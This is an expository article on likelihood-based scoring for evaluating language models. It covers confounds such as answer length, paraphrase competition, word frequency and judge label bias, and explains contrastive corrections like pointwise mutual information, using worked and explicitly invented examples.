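# Likelihood-Based Scoring in Automated Evaluation: Confounds and Contrastive Corrections

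## How probability becomes a score, and what else it measures

Likelihood-based scoring methods evaluate language models, or use them to evaluate text, by computing a score from the probability a model gives to a string of words. In a multiple-choice test scored this way, a program computes how much probability the model gives each listed option after the question and records the most probable option as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything. Researchers use similar calculations to get grades from a language model acting as a judge and to compare two versions of a model on the same response.

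An answer's probability also depends on factors that have little to do with its quality, such as its length, how common its words are, and how many other ways there are to say the same thing. A factor that changes the score but has no bearing on what the score is meant to measure is called a confound. A contrastive correction tries to remove the confound by scoring the same text under a second condition, the baseline, and subtracting that score from the original. Researchers disagree about when this works and what to subtract.

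Choices of this sort can change practical decisions. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian language models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two plausible evaluation setups. The two rankings were largely reversed, and the collection that looked best under one setup looked worst under the other. The setups differed in five respects, only one of which was an adjustment for answer length, so the results don't show that this adjustment alone caused the reversal. Still, a developer using these scores to choose training data would have picked a different collection depending on which setup was the default.

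### From tokens to a log-likelihood

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. In their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. They also show how a model can answer a question by predicting tokens. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be a likely next token, and once it is added to the text, "Darwin" should be the most likely next one.

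The chain rule gives the probability of a whole string as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate the probability of "I want English food" using a simple model that uses only the previous word to predict the next. The model was built from questions people asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. The factors are 0.25 (a sentence opens with "I"), 0.33 ("want" follows "I"), 0.0011 ("English" follows "want"), 0.5 ("food" follows "English") and 0.68 (the sentence ends there), and their product is 0.000031. A modern model uses all the preceding text to predict each token, but the multiplication is the same.

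Products like this shrink fast, because no factor exceeds one, and after enough tokens the number becomes too small for a computer to store. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their product. In natural logarithms, the restaurant sentence comes to −1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 = −10.39. This total is the log-likelihood of the string. It is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means a more probable string. One unexpected word can outweigh the rest of a sentence, as "English" does here. It rarely followed "want" in the Berkeley data, and it contributes about two thirds of the total.

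For evaluation the interesting quantity is the log-likelihood of an answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, given a question x:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their software, the LM Evaluation Harness, scores an answer. The program joins the question and answer into one text and runs the model over it once. It then adds up the log-probabilities the model gave to only the answer tokens. This takes little compute and works on models too weak to write a usable answer on their own.

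The sum measures how probable this exact string is as a continuation, in competition with every other string that could have appeared in its place. It does not measure whether the string is true.

### Three uses of the number

The oldest use of likelihood in language-model testing is ranking listed answers. The program computes the log-likelihood of each option and picks the highest. Qian and colleagues distinguish three layouts. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each option. In the lettered layout, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program scores only the letters. In the hybrid layout, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the program scores their full text. All three require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a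 test of higher mathematics with three options per question, ranks options by likelihood for models with public weights but must use generated answers for closed ones, so scores from the two groups come from different measurements.

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs, and the string being scored is usually a single token. The prompt contains the material and asks for a verdict. The evaluator reads the probabilities at the position where the verdict should appear, rather than taking the word the judge writes. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the total probability of all tokens that spell YES by the combined probability of the YES and NO tokens. With 0.6 on YES, 0.2 on NO and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75.

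Numerical grades work similarly. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the possible grades, weighting each by its probability, so a judge with 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" returns 34. Recording only the most likely grade would give 30 and hide that the judge was close to undecided. Probability-based scores also produce fewer ties. The chatbot leaderboard AlpacaEval 2.0 uses such scores, computing its headline win rate from the log-probabilities of one output token, according to *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026).

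The remaining use compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same response. Typically, one model has been trained on human preferences and the other is the model from which that training started. If training has doubled the probability of a response, the log ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. Multiplied by a constant, the log ratio is called the implicit reward, and some researchers use it to measure how good the response is. Because both models score identical wording, the starting model's probability serves as a built-in baseline.

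### What else moves the number

Surface-form competition is the splitting of a model's probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" more probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" more probability than "U.S. of A.". Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the model puts 0.45 on "United States", 0.30 on "USA", 0.02 on "Canada" and 0.001 on "U.S. of A.". About three quarters of its probability is on the right country, but if "U.S. of A." is the only wording of that country listed, "Canada" scores twenty times higher. This penalises answers that have many paraphrases, especially when the listed option is one of the rarer ones.

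Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would solve the problem if anyone could list them. The obstacle is that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of language-model evaluation.

Each additional token adds a number at or below zero to the total, so longer answers tend to score lower, as EleutherAI, the research group behind the harness, warns in its notes on multiple-choice scoring. For example, the question "What causes the tides?" might have two options, "wind" and "the gravitational pull of the Moon". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

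| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| gravitational | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| pull | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| of | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| the | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Moon | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| **Whole answer** | **0.049** | **−3.02** |
| wind | 0.06 | −2.81 |

The wrong answer, "wind", scores higher than the correct one, −2.81 against −3.02, even though the model gave "wind" a probability of only 0.06 and every token of the correct answer at least 0.40. Averaging per token would put the correct answer well ahead, but averaging has its own problems.

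The table also shows that the score falls mostly at tokens where the sentence could have gone several ways, rather than with length as such. Many of those other ways were also right, such as "the Moon", "the pull of the Moon" and "the Moon's gravity". The words "of" and "the", near the end, lower the score almost not at all, because by then little else could follow. In free text, a long answer scores lower partly because it has more points at which paraphrases take some of the probability. Length and wording are separate properties of an answer, but their penalties overlap, so adjusting for one will usually affect the other.

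How long a text is depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) scores pairs of sentences by summed log-probability, but its tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps each of the other English reflexive pronouns as one, so grammatically parallel sentences are not scored on equal terms.

A plain log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, but the log ratio of two models' probabilities can rise. *LaSeR* (2025) followed 32 written solutions to one competition mathematics problem and found that the log ratio of a trained model's probability to its starting model's rose as each solution got longer. This is expected if the trained model wrote the solutions, because on average it gives its own text more probability than the starting model does, so each token tends to add a little to the ratio.

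General frequency is the tendency of some strings to be probable whatever the question. For example, "I don't know" is a likely continuation of many questions, though it rarely answers them correctly. The same confound arises in linguistics, where researchers use string probability to test whether a model has learned grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Both are grammatical, but a well-calibrated model should give the first a higher probability because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about someone called Cordelia. If "herself" is added to the end of both, only the Cordelia sentence remains grammatical, yet the other may still get the higher probability because its underlying message is much more common. The paper reports a case of this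 in GPT-2, an early language model, which gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people usually write about one moon.

The model is predicting text sensibly, and the mistake is to read the probability as a measure of grammar. Linguists usually avoid this problem by comparing sentences that convey the same message and differ by a single error. Writers of multiple-choice questions can rarely do this, because the answers to a factual question are supposed to differ in content.

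Judges that return a single token avoid most of the problems with length and paraphrase, but their scores have another confound, a bias toward certain labels or grades before they see any evidence. Suppose a judge gives YES a probability of 0.70 when the prompt contains no answer, and 0.65 when a real answer is filled in. The answer has slightly lowered the probability of YES, even though 0.65 on its own would look like approval.

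Evidence that real judges have such leanings can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, gave a 5 to more than half of the responses it graded. The model might be biased toward 5, or the responses might have been good. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) separates bias from response quality by asking the judge for a random whole number within the grading range. An unbiased judge would produce every number equally often, but the models tested do not, and the pattern varies with the model, the task and the range.

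In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the responses the same but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Excellent" and 5 the worst grade. A judge that follows the descriptions should give each response the equivalent grade on the reversed scale. The researchers also had each judge repeat its grading on the normal scale, to measure how much its grades varied without the reversal. On a collection of news summaries, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B repeated its own grade 97.7% of the time, but gave the equivalent grade only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement dropped by more than their margin for noise in 30 of the 35 combinations. These drops show that the numbers affect grades in ways the rubric did not specify, but they don't establish that judges prefer particular digits. High numbers usually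 mean high quality in ordinary text, and a judge may fall back on that convention.

The order in which material appears can also affect the probability of a verdict token. Villuri and colleagues showed judges pairs of responses in both orders and compared the probabilities of the two verdict tokens at the first position of the output. Three small Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the setup. On 924 such pairs, the token comparison changed its winner with the order 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply. When the winner changed, the token comparison had almost always favored whichever response came first. The loss of accuracy was mostly small, partly because these judges were near chance on such pairs under either method. But the calculation returns a probability even when the judge was not about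 to give a verdict, and nobody can tell from the probability alone that this has happened.

### The main responses, and the idea of a baseline

Researchers respond to these confounds in four main ways. Some score the same text again, either without the question or with a different model, and subtract that baseline from the original score. Others constrain the answer format, for instance by having the model choose among letters, without adjusting the score. A third approach is to estimate the confound's effect explicitly. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes how the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 does this by fitting response length as a separate term in the statistical model that ranks the chatbots. Finally, some evaluators stop scoring by string probability and instead have the model write an answer, which a program, a person or another model checks.

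A baseline is an estimate of how probable the text would have been anyway. In the tides example, suppose the program scores both options again after only the word "Answer:". Without the question, "wind" might get a probability of 0.0005 and "the gravitational pull of the Moon" 0.000001 (again, invented figures). Adding the question multiplies the first probability by 120 and the second by 48,600. In logarithms, these gains are 4.8 and 10.8, so the correct answer now scores much higher. The log of the factor by which the question multiplies an answer's probability is called the answer's pointwise mutual information with the question.

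Instead of "Answer:", the baseline can be an empty input, a short phrase typical of the task, a placeholder such as "N/A" in place of the material to be judged, a weaker model given the same prompt, or the same model before its preference training. Each makes a different assumption about how probable the text would have been anyway, and the corrected score depends on that assumption as much as on the original score. If the second prompt had been "The tides are caused by", the longer phrase would have been probable there too, and the subtraction would have cancelled most of its lead.

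## What subtracting a baseline removes and what it leaves

In the tides example, the question raised the right answer's probability by a much larger factor than the wrong answer's. Ranking answers by this factor removes much of the effect of wording, because a phrase that is improbable after the question is usually improbable without it. It also removes the effect of each answer's general popularity, which is sometimes evidence about which answer is right.

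### Pointwise mutual information and its symmetry

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a question x and an answer y is

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when the question raises the answer's probability, negative when it lowers it, and zero when it makes no difference. Log-likelihoods add up over tokens, so PMI does too. Each token contributes its log-probability after the question minus its log-probability after the baseline text, with the same earlier answer tokens in both cases. A token that the words before it make almost certain, such as "Angeles" after "Los", contributes close to zero.

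Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 estimates of P(y), the probability of the answer without the question, "vary wildly". These models were not trained to estimate the probability of an excerpt with no preceding text, and many answers are very rare on the web. The researchers therefore replaced P(y) with the probability of the answer after a short string typical of the task, which gives domain-conditional PMI. For "The bar closed because", the baseline text is "because". For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it is "? the answer is:". Evaluators still use such baselines. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, scores three question-answering tests with "Answer:" as the baseline and adjusts for length on five others.

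PMI is symmetric. The probability of seeing x and y together equals P(y | x) P(x), and it also equals P(x | y) P(y). Dividing both expressions by P(x) P(y) gives

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

When a program compares several answers to one question, P(x) is the same for all of them and cannot affect their order. Ranking answers by PMI is therefore the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. The ratio can help with paraphrases because the model scores one fixed string, the question, after each answer, so the answers no longer split probability with their own paraphrases.

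Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this by having GPT-3 score reasons why the bar closed. The model gives "it was crowded" a higher raw probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Small changes in wording also have large effects. The log-likelihood of "it was 3 AM" is about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes an equally good answer some 55 times less probable. The researchers then reversed the sentence and scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and "It was 3:30AM so". The log-likelihood was about −12 both times, higher than after the version about crowding.

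The two directions agree exactly only if all the probabilities are consistent with one another. A language model's probabilities may not be, because the evaluator measures each one with a separate prompt, and "so" is not a perfect inverse of "because".

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y given the question x is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). Because PMI is symmetric, it keeps P(x | y) and drops P(y), which amounts to treating every answer as equally likely before the question is read.

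### Separating the concept from the wording

Dropping P(y) would be harmless if it measured only how unusual the wording is, but it also measures how common the idea is. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, supply notation that helps to pull these apart. They write G for the set of all strings that express the same concept as a listed option. "Whirlpool bath", "bath" and "bathtub" might belong to one such set. The probability of the listed string is then the probability of the concept times the share of that probability which goes to this particular wording:

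P(y | x) = P(G | x) × P(y | G, x)

A score free of surface-form competition would use only P(G | x), but nobody can usually list every string in G. Splitting the baseline in the same way turns the ratio into

P(y | x) / P(y) = [P(G | x) / P(G)] × [P(y | G, x) / P(y | G)]

The wording cancels if the last bracket equals one, which happens only when the choice of words, given the concept, does not depend on the question. Even then, P(G | x) is still divided by P(G), the concept's own base rate. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that there is no reason in principle to expect PMI to pick the same option as the ideal score.

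Holtzman and colleagues' main example, a question from CommonsenseQA, illustrates the difference. It asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "coffee cup". The figures below are invented.

| Option | Concept after the question | Concept in the baseline | Share of this wording | String after the question | String in the baseline | Ratio |
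|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 12 |
| Puddle | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 1.5 |
| Coffee cup | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |

The model strongly favours a bath, but most people would call it a bath or a bathtub, so the string "whirlpool bath" receives only 2% of the concept's probability. The puddle therefore has the higher raw probability, 0.027 against 0.012 for "whirlpool bath". Dividing by the baseline probability corrects this, because the 2% share appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The resulting ratio is 12 for "whirlpool bath" and 1.5 for the puddle.

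With "coffee cup" on the list, however, the cup has the highest ratio. The question makes a cup 20 times more probable than its baseline, perhaps because any mention of water makes vessels more probable. The cup is still an improbable answer, with a concept probability of 1 in 500, compared with 3 in 5 for the bath. Its ratio is high because its baseline is so low that a small absolute rise is a large proportional one.

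The table also assumes that "whirlpool bath" has the same share of its concept with and without the question. Suppose instead that the question is about washing a toddler. People seldom use the phrase in that setting, so the share might fall from 0.02 to 0.001. The string's probability after the question is then 0.0006, below its baseline of 0.001. The ratio drops to 0.6, below even the puddle's 1.5, although the model's probability that the answer is a bath has not changed.

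### Questions that compete for an answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues' objection to PMI follows from its symmetry. Ranking answers to a question by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. For any one answer, these probabilities sum to one over all possible questions, so an answer that fits many questions gives each of them only a small share, and its PMI comes out artificially low. Raw probability has a similar problem, because the probability given a question is split among different wordings of the same answer.

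Suppose the question is what firefighters spray on most fires, and the options are "water" and "foam". This question might make up 0.001 of the questions answered by "water" and 0.01 of those answered by "foam". PMI then ranks foam above water, by a likelihood ratio of ten. But if "water" is 200 times more common than "foam" as an answer in general, Bayes' rule makes water 20 times more probable once the question is known. PMI ranks them the other way because subtracting the baseline removes the difference in how common the two answers are.

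Whether general popularity is evidence depends on how the test writer chose the wrong options. Suppose the writer puts down the right answer and then adds a wrong one, drawn at random in proportion to baseline probability. If the two options are "whirlpool bath" and "coffee cup", either the bath is right and the cup was drawn at random, which has a probability of 0.012 × 0.0001, or the cup is right and the bath was drawn at random, which has a probability of 0.002 × 0.001. The second is more likely, by 20 to 12. The ratio gives exactly the right odds in this case, because a string as rare as "coffee cup" would hardly ever be drawn by chance. *PromptNCE* (2026) derives the result for any number of options. If the wrong options come from the baseline distribution, the probability that a given option is the right one is proportional to the exponential of its PMI.

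Real test writers rarely work like this. CommonsenseQA encourages its contributors to write tempting wrong answers, and a cup is tempting in a question about water because cups hold water, so its presence on the list is no sign that it is right. Strictly, the raw probability should be divided by the chance that the writer would offer the string as a wrong answer to this particular question, and a neutral prompt gives only a crude estimate of that chance. If a writer picks wrong options without regard to how common they are, no division is needed and, apart from the effects of wording, the raw probability is the better guide.

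Some tasks have no writer. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) uses a PMI-style score to rank possible diagnoses for a patient's account of their symptoms, so that frequent diagnoses don't dominate. The score suits someone who wants to know which diagnosis fits the account best. A doctor deciding what the patient probably has would also want the base rate, because a common illness that fits fairly well is often more likely than a rare one that fits perfectly. The model's baseline would be an unreliable source for that rate, because it reflects how often people write an illness's name as well as how many people have it.

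### A general model of signal and nuisance

The same reasoning applies when the baseline is something other than a missing question, such as a weaker model. The following model is a simplification constructed for this discussion, not a result from the literature. Let an answer's log-likelihood S be the sum of a signal q, which reflects what the evaluator wants to measure, and a nuisance n, which reflects everything else, such as rare wording. The baseline score B contains some of each:

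S = q + n

B = kq + mn

Here k is the strength of the signal in the baseline and m is the strength of the nuisance there. Subtracting the baseline with a weight c gives

S − cB = (1 − ck)q + (1 − cm)n

Ordinary PMI has c = 1. Both scores also contain random error. If the errors are independent, the corrected score has an error variance of σ_S² + c²σ_B², which is never smaller than the original score's σ_S².

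Subtracting a baseline works perfectly if it removes the nuisance term and leaves the signal term intact. This requires a baseline that contains the nuisance, contains little of the signal, matches the original score in scale so that cm is close to 1, and has little error of its own. The table shows the effect of subtraction, with c = 1 and no random error, when a right answer scores 2 higher than a wrong one on the signal and 3 lower on the nuisance.

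| Baseline | k | m | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −1 |
| Nuisance only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Misses the nuisance | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Contains the signal too | 1.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Nuisance too weak | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Nuisance too strong | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The last row looks like a success only because the right answer happened to have the rarer wording. The correction reversed the nuisance, so it rewards rare wording as much as the raw score penalized it. A right answer that led by 3 on the nuisance would score 2 − 3 = −1 and lose to a wrong answer with rarer wording.

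Random error can put the wrong answer ahead even when the correction is otherwise perfect. If the baseline contains only the nuisance, at the right scale (k = 0 and m = 1), but the comparison of the two answers has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, the right answer's lead of 2 turns negative about a quarter of the time. With such a baseline, full subtraction reduces the total unwanted variation only if the variance of the baseline's error, σ_B², is smaller than the variance of the nuisance across answers, V. The best weight is c = V / (V + σ_B²), so a noisy baseline should be only partly subtracted. When the two variances are equal, the best weight is one half.

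The baseline can contain some signal. Subtracting a small amount of it still reduces the nuisance relative to the signal whenever m is greater than k. If m and k are equal, both parts shrink by the same factor, and only the added error can change the ranking. When the baseline is a weaker model, k is roughly how much of the stronger model's good judgement it shares.

In the bath example, k differs from pair to pair. The concepts "bath" and "puddle" differ by 3.0 in log-probability after the question and by 0.9 in the baseline, so k is about 0.3 and the subtraction keeps most of the signal. "Bath" and "coffee cup" differ by 5.7 after the question and by 6.2 in the baseline, so k is about 1.09 and the subtraction reverses the signal. A single k for a whole test is an average, so a correction that works overall can still fail on individual questions.

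Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a similar division in a different field. A program that identifies bacteria from their DNA needs to recognise sequences from kinds of bacteria absent from its training data. One approach is to train a model on the DNA of known bacteria and flag any sequence to which it gives a low log-likelihood. This separated known from unknown bacteria with a score of only 0.626, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The log-likelihood depended heavily on the share of a sequence's letters that were G or C. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and an unknown sequence could get a high log-likelihood because of it without containing any pattern specific to the known groups.

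The researchers trained a second model of the same design as a baseline, using the same DNA with randomly chosen letters replaced, usually at a rate of 10% to 20%. The replacements break up the distinctive patterns but leave the general composition recognisable. Subtracting this model's log-likelihood improved detection. The researchers assumed that both models capture the background equally well (m = 1) and that the original model responds more sharply to the distinctive patterns (a small k). The replacement rate affects both assumptions, because too few replacements would leave the patterns in the baseline and too many would remove the background as well. Ren and colleagues tune the rate on a small set of unfamiliar examples, or on simulated ones.

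Later work on the method stresses how strong these assumptions are. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) notes that both models must capture the background equally well, and proposes a method that requires no second model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a user must first identify the data's background statistics. *Resultant* (2024) derives when the subtraction helps on average. Subtracting a background model increases the average score of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar ones only if the background model alone gives the unfamiliar inputs a higher average log-likelihood, which the method does not ensure.

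The derivation carries over to multiple-choice tests. Subtracting a baseline increases the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones only if the baseline scores the wrong ones higher on average. An evaluator can check this on any test with an answer key. But the average lead does not determine accuracy. Suppose the right answer always leads by 2 on the signal, while the nuisance adds 3 to that lead on half the questions and subtracts 3 on the other half. A perfect correction leaves the average lead at 2 but raises accuracy from 50% to 100%.

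### Baselines that miss the confound or contain the signal

A reasonable-looking neutral prompt can still miss the confound. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) scores language models on puzzles whose prompts display a menu of three, four or six options. Its first neutral prompt had no menu. The researchers replaced it with neutral prompts that include the menu, because a model's preference for certain option strings arises only when they appear on a menu, and that preference changes with the number of options. The menu-free score measured some other preference, so subtracting it left the relevant one in place.

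The opposite problem arises when the baseline score already separates good answers from bad. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this happens with HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. An earlier language model wrote the wrong continuations, and many of them stay on topic but are odd in themselves. A model can detect the oddness without reading the passage, so the baseline score includes much of the difference between right and wrong answers, and PMI subtracts it. HellaSwag is one of three datasets on which PMI did not consistently perform better in their experiments.

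*BUZZY* (2026) reviews several studies in which models answered multiple-choice questions better than chance from the options alone. Whether that ability counts as signal depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a model understood the question has good reason to subtract it, since a model could earn the same points without reading the question. Someone who uses the score to select true statements would lose useful evidence by subtracting it, because odd statements are often false. The subtraction is the same in both cases, and only the evaluator can decide which parts of the score belong to q and which to n.

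Subtracting a baseline can also remove credit for fluency. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop early chatbots from replying "I don't know" to everything. One such system gave that as its top reply to "How old are you?", well ahead of "Twenty-five". They subtracted a multiple of the reply's log-likelihood without the message, which lowers the score of stock replies but also of grammatical ones, because good grammar makes a sentence probable in any conversation. With a weight below 1, bad grammar should in theory still reduce the total score, since it lowers the original score more than the subtraction raises it, but ungrammatical replies still got through in practice.

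As a remedy, they subtracted the baseline only for the first few words of a reply. Those words largely determine the topic of the rest, and the grammatical errors tended to come later. On a collection of Twitter conversations, the adjusted method raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86. That version also included a term for reply length, so the subtraction may not account for the whole gain.

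### How much of the baseline to subtract

Li and colleagues also show what a partial subtraction does. By Bayes' rule, ranking replies by log P(y | x) − c log P(y) is the same as ranking them by

(1 − c) log P(y | x) + c log P(x | y)

At c = 0 the score is the raw log-likelihood, and at c = 1 it is PMI. Weights in between keep part of the base rate and part of the penalty for rare wording. In the bath example, setting c = 0.5 divides each probability by the square root of its baseline, which gives 0.38 for the bath and 0.20 for both the puddle and the coffee cup. The bath scores highest at any weight between about 0.28 and 0.78, while the puddle scores highest at c = 0 and the cup at c = 1.

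Such a weight is hard to find without looking at the answers. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, proposes setting it separately for each question, reasoning that a model relies less on general frequency when the question gives it useful information. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities after the question with those after a neutral prompt. The weight is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, meaning the question has added nothing, and 0 if they do not overlap at all, which leaves the raw score unchanged.

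Kumar tested two versions of this rule, which measure the overlap differently, on GPT-2 XL. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Raw score | Full subtraction | Scaled subtraction, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 70.7 | 60.0 | 71.6 and 70.8 |
| MCTACO (timing of events) | 61.9 | 57.1 | 64.5 and 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 37.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 and 49.7 |

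On PIQA and MCTACO, full subtraction hurt performance, and scaling it down avoided the harm. On CommonsenseQA, full subtraction helped a great deal, and scaling it down made one version slightly worse and the other slightly better. If the baseline contained signal, full subtraction would be expected to cause a large loss, but a noisy baseline or too much weight on the nuisance could also cause one, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. The scaling rule is also rough. It uses only the first token of the answer and gives every option of a question the same weight, so it cannot adjust for an individual option with an unreliable baseline, such as the coffee cup.

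A researcher can estimate the weight from human ratings. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) did this for judging grammar by probability in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* A common formula takes a sentence's log-likelihood, subtracts the summed log-frequencies of its tokens, and divides by length, giving the subtraction a weight of 1 for every model. The researchers instead fitted the weight to English speakers' ratings of 1,450 sentences. The fitted weight was below 1 for every model they tested and generally lower for larger models, though all of them still needed a substantial adjustment for token frequency.

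They trace this to rare words. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but common in a chemistry article, and larger models are better at using the surrounding text to predict it. Word frequency therefore affects their log-likelihoods less, but the frequency baseline doesn't change, so subtracting it with a weight of 1 removes too much. The full formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17, but it also included a new term for length. Without that term, fitting the frequency weight improved the correlation little or not at all.

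Fitting the weight requires trustworthy labels from the same kind of task, which an evaluator trying out a new test may not have. If the right weight does fall as models grow, using the same weight for every model will overcorrect the larger models most and understate their advantage over smaller ones. Fitting a separate weight to each model avoids this, but the ranking then depends on how well each weight was estimated.

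## The case for subtracting the answer's prior probability

Subtracting an answer's full prior, the probability a model gives it without seeing the question, requires no labelled answers, whereas fitting a weight for the prior does. That was a large part of the method's appeal in 2021, when researchers wanted to know what language models could do on a task without seeing any examples of it. Holtzman and colleagues made the best-known case for the subtraction, arguing that raw probability made GPT-2 and GPT-3 look less capable than they were. Later work kept the subtraction but justified it on the grounds that a model should not be able to score points without the question.

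### Choosing a concept or writing a string

A person taking a multiple-choice test chooses from a list of options, but in the cloze layout a language model never sees the list. Holtzman and colleagues argue that this changes the task. The person has to pick the option that best fits the question, whereas the raw score measures how likely the model is to write that exact option. The score also reflects what people tend to put on websites, which is a poor guide to what is plausible.

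They describe the intended task as "choose the hypothesis that explains the premise", and PMI comes closer to it because it measures how strongly the question and the option are associated. They also think PMI doesn't go far enough, because the program still scores each option separately. The model therefore cannot compare the options, as it would need to for "all of the above".

A domain string, a short text typical of the task, replaced the unconditional baseline partly because the unconditional estimates were erratic. With nothing before the option, the baseline would also measure the wrong thing. After "The bar closed because", the model gives more probability to clauses that state a cause, which raises the scores of both "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The word "because" alone has the same effect. With "because" as the baseline text, the prior therefore measures how common each option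 is as a cause of anything, and subtracting it leaves only what "The bar closed" contributes.

The domain string is usually just the end of the prompt, such as "The story continues:" for choosing a story's ending, or "The answer to this question will be" for sorting questions by the type of answer they need. Someone has to write one for each task, but this takes little extra work because every task needs a prompt anyway.

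### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 splits of 13 datasets, counting the easy and hard halves of a test as separate splits. In the main experiment the models saw no worked examples. They compared the raw log-likelihood, the log-likelihood averaged per token, PMI with a domain string, and the baseline alone, which ignores the question. They also had figures for contextual calibration on five splits.

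By their count, PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the splits, depending on model size. PMI's share was lowest with the largest model, but the next-best method there, length normalisation, was best or tied on only 18.75%. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's percentage accuracy on seven of the splits.

| Test | Random guessing | Baseline alone | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI |
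|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 51.9 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
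| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The "baseline alone" column offers a likely explanation for the very large gain on OpenBookQA. Picking whichever option is most probable after "the answer is:" gets 10.6% of the questions right, less than half the accuracy of guessing. The wrong options on this test are systematically the more probable strings, which biases the raw score against the right answer, and the subtraction removes that bias. CommonsenseQA has a milder bias of the same kind and a smaller gain. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the baseline alone does much better than guessing, and PMI scores below the raw log-likelihood. COPA is an exception, because its baseline does somewhat better than guessing and PMI still gains four points.

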